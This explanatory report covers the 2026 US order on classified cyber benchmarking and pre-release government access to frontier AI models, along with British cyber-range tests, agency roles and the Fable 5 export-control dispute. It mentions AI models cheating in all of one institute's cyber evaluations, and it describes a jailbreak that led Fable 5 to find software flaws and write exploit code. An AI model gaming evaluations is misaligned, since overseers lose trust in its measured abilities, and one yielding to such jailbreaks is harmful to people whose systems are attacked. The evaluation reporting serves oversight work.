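# Classified benchmarking, pre-release government access and trusted partner programmes for frontier AI developers

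## How frontier models are tested in public, and what secrecy changes

Classified benchmarking, pre-release government access and trusted partner programmes are the three parts of a voluntary arrangement between the US government and developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified test of how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with the government. Trusted partners are organisations that use a model before general release, usually to find and fix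 weaknesses in their own systems.

Companies, academics and the British and American governments had tested AI models for hacking ability for years before the order, and had published much of what they found. Outsiders can inspect only this public testing in detail, so it is the obvious basis for judging secret testing.

### What testers measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone seriously tries to draw out the ability. For hacking, testers want to know whether the model can find a weakness in a computer system and use it to break in, how well protected a system it can handle, and how much human help it needs. Separate tests cover whether the developer would let an ordinary customer use the model this way.

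Most capability evaluations rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so testers can compare their scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, summarises the draft as three stages: decide what to measure and pick a benchmark, run it, then analyse and report the results. The tester's choices at each stage can change the score.

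In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model, or use it to attack something else, following whatever looks promising rather than a fixed task list. They produce a list of attacks that worked and a judgement of how bad each one is, and these results are hard to compare across models or teams. Organisations use the term differently. In NIST's ARIA programme, red-teaming means probing for adversarial or malicious use, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The international network of government testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), puts red-teaming and safeguard tests in one category and leaves both out of its guidance on automated testing.

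Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests, and a test of safeguards measures how often they work. Some tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse. OpenAI, for example, reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure doesn't measure how well Astra could hack in the remaining cases. A single number like this can't distinguish a dangerous model with strong safeguards from a harmless model with none.

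Capability scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A large part of this is how long testers let the model work, which they measure in tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, found in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack with 10 million tokens, and 16 in later tests with up to 100 million.

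Testers sometimes limit a model on purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a follow-up from May 2026, capped each task at 2.5 million tokens so that new models could be compared with old ones. The institute acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate its measure, the length of task a model can complete reliably. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or a low token cap, and readers need to know the cap to tell which.

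Developers gather results of all these kinds in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is a related document that covers the company's monitoring and its internal and external jailbreak testing. The developer decides what goes into these documents. Even without secrecy, outside evaluators provide only a partial check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes them as getting inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

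### A specimen: the British tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a short public account of two kinds of test on the model.

The first kind was the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty. At the upper two, it averaged each model's results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

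Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together. To test whether models can carry out such a sequence, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that form a path from first access to final goal. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. In the set-up that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, the model operates through a simple agent program with a standard kit of hacking tools and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still earns partial credit.

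Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Because the ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

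Outsiders can check a report like this. Because AISI gives the number of attempts, readers can calculate that 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% interval). Because AISI also published a paper on the ranges, they can see that the human time for the 32-step attack is 14 hours in the paper but 20 in the April evaluation, with no explanation of the change. Neither point overturns the finding, but both affect how much weight it can bear. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on the model, including the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks.

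In its May follow-up, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With samples this small, some of the improvement could be luck, though results improved on both ranges. AISI treated the improvement as real and warned that later versions of a model can change the estimate of its abilities without any new release. This matters for any system of thresholds, because a score applies only to the snapshot tested and the budget used.

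Readers could not rerun the tests because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale. They also could not see what the model did during the tests, which matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone who sees only the final scores has to trust the testers to have caught any cheating.

### How fast the specimen went out of date

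AISI had predicted in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike its predecessors, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The model starts with a network connection and no login, and has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research department's systems.

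*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

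Caveats take up much of the technical report. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them: AISI had the cyber safeguards off, nobody was on duty to respond to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI also misconfigured a router by mistake, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and so skip breaking in from outside. It published the mistake along with the result, which gives readers enough information to argue that the mistake spoils the test.

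AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from 10 to 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. Pre-release access therefore does not require secrecy, since a government can test a model before its release and still publish the method, the budget, the number of attempts and its own errors a few weeks later.

### Classified, and merely unpublished

The 2026 order calls for a "classified benchmarking process", and "classified" is a legal term. The basic rules for classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Authorised officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they judge that its release could harm national security. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The 2026 order does not specify which level applies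 to the benchmark.

A person needs a clearance to see classified material. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust that person with information up to a given level. Normally only US citizens can get one, which constrains AI companies with many foreign researchers. Even with a clearance, a person can see a piece of information only if whoever holds it decides that they need it for a particular piece of government work, a rule known as "need to know". Intelligence agencies also add compartments, each with its own list of people, so someone with a Top Secret clearance can still be barred from most Top Secret material.

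The rules also limit people to reading or discussing the more sensitive material in approved rooms, with their phones left outside, and to storing or sending it on approved government networks separate from the open internet. This complicates AI testing because frontier models run on large clusters of chips in commercial data centres, and testers may not put secret test tasks there unless the government has approved the systems. Testing therefore requires either bringing the model to the secret network or getting part of the company's own infrastructure approved.

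A lot of AI test material is secret in a much weaker sense than classified information. Test-makers routinely withhold tasks to keep them out of training data, where a model could learn the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST platform that grades models on exclusive data. The owner of such material can show it to a critic under a confidentiality agreement, or publish it at any time. Someone who leaks it risks being sued or fired. Only the government can release classified information, and leaking it can be a crime.

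The order has produced a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework that sets out how developers and the government work together. A company's measurements of its own model normally start outside the classification system, because the government neither owns nor controls them. But if a cleared employee learns the threshold in a briefing, repeating it in the company chat would disclose classified information.

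If the example above were classified, only cleared people with a need to know could see the number of attempts, the token budget, the model version, the state of its safeguards and the misconfigured router. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but makes no similar provision for the public. Secrecy also has benefits, because it keeps tasks out of training data and lets testers use real weaknesses in real systems that nobody could safely publish.

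### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian model-testing body inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models are covered frontier models.

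The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of services such as power grids and hospitals defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House and has briefed companies on the framework. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department and has no formal role in the American arrangement. CAISI has tested frontier models for longer than any of the other American bodies, but the order does not name it. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director.

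### From the first agreements to the order

- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signs its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that year it and its British counterpart jointly test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI publishes accounts of the two tests in November and December.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It goes on testing models.
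- April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they can secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI publishes its evaluation the same month.
- In the run-up to the order: CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiates the two from 2024. Axios notes that the news came a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of AI models.
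- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. The lead on testing for advanced hacking ability passes to NSA.

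## What the June 2026 order asks for and what is known of the framework

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The three were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director, who heads ONCD), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST).

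The order leaves most of what a developer would want to know to the framework, which the White House has shown only to companies it invited. Outsiders know of the framework from a few remarks by officials and from briefing attendees who talked to reporters, so its contents are much less certain than the text of the order.

### The benchmark and who applies it

Clause (a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and for a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Hacking is the only ability it mentions, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order gives no score, task or example from which a developer could guess the threshold. The Congressional Research Service listed the missing definition among the issues Congress might want to examine.

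The next sentence, on who decides, is less clear than most accounts suggest. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the previous sentence tells officials to "determine" the threshold. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold but doesn't name anyone to judge whether a particular model meets it. Most readers assume that the director does both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes the director's job as deciding which systems meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises this double role, arguing that nobody outside NSA would validate either the standard or the decisions about individual models.

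Before deciding whether a model belongs above the threshold, NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Treasury and Commerce help build the benchmark but are not on this list. None of those consulted has a veto, so if CISA's director thought a model belonged above the threshold and NSA's director disagreed, the NSA director's decision would stand.

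### What a developer may do

Under clause (b) of the framework, developers "would be able to" do three things. They could ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They could also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

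The 30 days end at the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports give public release as the end point instead. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, for example, wrote that the labs have up to 30 days to submit models "prior to their public release". NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) gives only "before release".

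The difference could amount to months, because the order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage and no date for general release. A developer could follow the order exactly by giving the government a covered model on 1 March, waiting the full 30 days, letting banks and utilities use it for two months, and releasing it to the public at the end of May. The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself among the trusted partners.

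The clause gives the government access only to *covered* models, so the 30-day period cannot start until someone has decided that the model is covered. The order sets no limit on how long the testing for that decision can take. It also does not specify what the government should do with the model during the 30 days. The government could run more tests, look for weaknesses in government networks, or both. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves their content to the framework.

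Section 2 of the order treats covered frontier models partly as tools for defenders, so designation isn't meant as a penalty. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also directs Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the AI industry and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and that the resources for building the benchmark were unclear.

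### The clause on licensing

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but Congress could still create such a requirement, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Defense One slightly overstates the clause by describing it as a prohibition.

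Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president conceded nothing by making the scheme voluntary. A compulsory one would have required either a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order invokes no such statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only".

Under Section 5, the order also gives no one a right they could enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue under the order and would need a contract with its own terms.

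### From 90 days to 30

The plan changed considerably in the five weeks before the signing. In late April ONCD met separately with technology and cyber companies and with trade groups to discuss models such as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was then discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. That would have made testing close to a condition of selling to government. Later in May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited people familiar with the drafting, who described a voluntary scheme covering models before their release, in which NSA might run classified tests.

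President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR attributes this to concerns that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly raised. According to NHPR, Trump said he withdrew because the order might weaken the American lead over China.

The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model before other trusted partners got it. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The only other notable change BGR found was that NIST's consulting role now goes through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the two versions "practically the same document". The government still sets the threshold and helps choose the partners.

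Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 30 days is generous. The British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November took four days for a single cyber range, and a full evaluation involves many such tests. Fourteen days would probably have been long enough to run an existing benchmark but too short to investigate many unexpected results.

### A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmarking process but contains no instruction to classify the framework, which many policymakers expected to read. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Asked about its contents, the official suggested, without confirming, that it was unclassified: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

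If the framework is unclassified, a company's lawyers and engineers, including foreign staff, can read it without clearances unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. They would still need clearances to see the threshold and the test tasks.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction seems right, because a developer can train a model on leaked test tasks or keep a model just under a known threshold, but knowing who signs the access agreement wouldn't help it cheat.

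One policy researcher has requested the framework under freedom-of-information law. It had not been published by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) appeared. The unknowns Conner lists include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

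### What companies heard on 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The White House then held staff-level meetings with industry on 4 August to go through the result. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended, and Mitchell adds Google. Two days later, a source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room. Both accounts could be true, since there was more than one meeting.

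Accounts also differ on how finished the framework was. The official who spoke to Axios called it complete, while Forlini described attendees reviewing a "current draft". Some people at the briefing told Mitchell that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because officials expect to revise the document as the technology changes. Statements about its contents therefore describe the early August version.

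The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. By that account, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The framework's definition is of a different kind from the order's. The order sets a threshold of hacking ability, and a model above a fixed threshold stays above it. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when rivals overtake it, even though it hacks as well as before. "National security risks" could also include biology or other fields that the order leaves out. The framework's definition may only describe which developers should come forward, with the NSA threshold then settling each case, or the two definitions may conflict. Which reading is right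 could affect whether a company is still covered after rivals overtake its model.

Axios also reported several working rules:

- During the 30 days the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. The account leaves open whether these are government employees, the developer's, or both.
- Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
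- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.
- Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework altogether.

The preference for near-final versions makes test results more relevant, because testers get the model that customers will use. But if they find something alarming, the developer has little time left to retrain the model and will probably have to rely on stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The order itself refers to "model(s) under development", so it allows for earlier contact.

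Nobody has reported a list of trusted partners, and it is unclear whether a foreign government could be one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the European Union declined to comment on the question and Britain did not respond.

### Why open-weight models are outside

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion of open-weight models comes from the framework, which, according to Axios, also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told Mitchell's sources that they might add open-weight models later.

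The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Testing before release therefore matters more for such a model than for one that a company runs on its own servers, where it can still tighten the safeguards after launch.

The administration's reasons seem to be commercial and strategic. On the day of the briefings, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the Black Hat security conference that the government wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* places this goal in the context of increasingly capable and cheaper open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American review would slow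 American open models but not Chinese ones. Cairncross also argued that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished processing it, and preferred a flexible structure for exchanging information.

Some smaller and open-source labs told Fortune they feared that frameworks like this one, which excludes open models, could entrench closed models as the "government-approved" choice. A hospital or bank that wants a model the government has examined would have only closed ones to choose from.

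The government can still download and test open-weight models once they are public. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek V4, for example. But under the exclusion, the government loses the chance to learn that an American open-weight model is dangerous before its developer releases it.

### NSA as judge, customer and adviser

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It instructs them to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encourages them to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

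Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the memorandum also gives NSA's AI Security Center the task of helping willing companies protect their technology, for instance through joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and stronger data-centre security. One threat is distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one.

NSA therefore has three roles in its dealings with a developer. It judges whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, wants to use the same model in its own work, and offers advice on protecting it from theft.

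Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August that "We want access to all the models". That goes further than the order, which deals only with covered models. Kosiba described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. As Defense One pointed out, "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one to test classified networks. The remarks did not establish that the pre-release scheme was fully operating.

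NSA already had some models by other routes. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Clause (b) of the order requires terms on how the government may use a model it receives early, but nobody outside the process knows whether those terms confine NSA to testing.

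### Should NSA or CAISI lead?

While the order was still in draft, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to Washington Post reporting that Nextgov/FCW cites. The signed text formally settled the question in NSA's favour, but they continued to disagree.

NSA's strongest qualification is its expertise. It attacks and defends networks, and has some of the government's best technical cyber talent. It can compare a model's performance with what real intruders do, including methods that no public benchmark could contain. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defence. He also wanted Commerce involved.

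CAISI already had relationships with developers through its testing agreements. Its remit also goes beyond hacking to other abilities that matter for national security, such as help with biology. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in industry argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency. A company might prefer that because customers abroad may be uneasy about a product that an American spy agency handled before launch, and because NSA, unlike a standards body, has an interest in powerful hacking models.

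Much of the dispute is about the purpose of the test. NSA is the natural choice if the aim is to warn the government privately about a new hacking tool, and secrecy then does little harm. But if the test is also meant to reassure hospitals, allies and the public that someone competent has checked, the tester needs a reputation for independence, and in June CAISI had a better claim to one than NSA did.

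That claim has since weakened. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By 8 November its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A civilian tester that reports to the White House and no longer publishes research offers few of the advantages that OpenAI and others wanted.

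NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that NSA belongs to TRAINS, a testing taskforce led by CAISI that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Horizon reports that NSA's AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations. So CAISI's staff may well contribute to tests under the order, although the order gives them no formal role.

CISA and ONCD are too weak to balance NSA. CISA shares formal responsibility for the benchmark and the framework, but in June it was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year. ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting of the order and has a consulting role at nearly every step, but it has only a few dozen staff.

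### Changes since September

The framework is easy to confuse with a later voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers how companies check themselves. It commits them to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Trump posted the accord's text online the same day, but the White House has not published the text of the framework.

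On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

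*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027. The Associated Press describes the task force's job as coordinating the federal effort on AI and mentions no power to test or designate models, so on paper the NSA director still makes those decisions. CISA has no seat on the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

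*Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run the Office of the National Cyber Director until the Senate acts on Kirsten Davies, the nominee for National Cyber Director. The order requires NSA to consult the National Cyber Director, among others, before a designation. While Clayton holds both posts, NSA would be consulting the official who oversees it and the other intelligence agencies, rather than someone outside them.

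### What is documented, reported and unknown

| Question | In the order | Said by officials or reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Hacking ability at or above a classified threshold | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, with national security risks (Axios) | The threshold, and how the two definitions fit together |
| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consultation | Officials from several agencies take part in the review (Axios) | Who runs the tests day to day, and CAISI's share |
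| Are open-weight models included? | No distinction between open and closed | Excluded, though officials may add them later (Mitchell) | What would lead officials to add them |
| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials prefer near-final versions (Axios) | How long designation takes beforehand |
| What may the government do with the model? | Terms on use and confidentiality must apply | Secure storage, limited access and logs (Axios) | Whether NSA may use it in operations |
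| Who are the trusted partners? | Developer and government choose them together | No list reported | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Is the scheme running? | Framework due by 1 August 2026 | Complete by the deadline, according to a White House official (Axios) | Which developers have joined, and whether NSA has designated any model |

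## Deciding whether to take part

A developer with a new model can respond to the order in roughly four ways. It can ignore the scheme and release the model as planned. It can let CAISI test the model under an agreement without approaching NSA. It can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model and go no further. Or it can take part in full, which adds the 30-day access period and the joint choice of trusted partners.

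The order penalises none of these choices. A company's choice will therefore depend mostly on how it expects the government to treat developers that stay out, and on whether taking part offers any protection. The best evidence on both points is a dispute that began ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that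 unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the Amazon report within days of the launch.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice", to get a licence before letting any foreign national anywhere in the world use either model. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). A source close to the company told Fox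 Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its older models stayed available.

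Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from anonymous officials. One told Fox Business that the cause was Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the jailbreak. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. People close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5.

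Accounts of the jailbreak conflict. Fox Business reported that it unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its account is much more specific. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which only chosen partners had. The suspicion about China would explain the restriction, but that suspicion rests on a single unnamed source.

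Some observers suspected that the Trump administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought that Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous its models were.

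Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence for something. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop chips from reaching particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. For legal authority, Lutnick cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

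Neither fits the letter well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to users in Canada and China. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress is considering a bill that would extend export control to remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't yet have that power.

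Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign rival copy some of a model's ability without access to the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

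**Who lost access.** According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. By then, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations, including critical infrastructure operators, in more than 15 countries.

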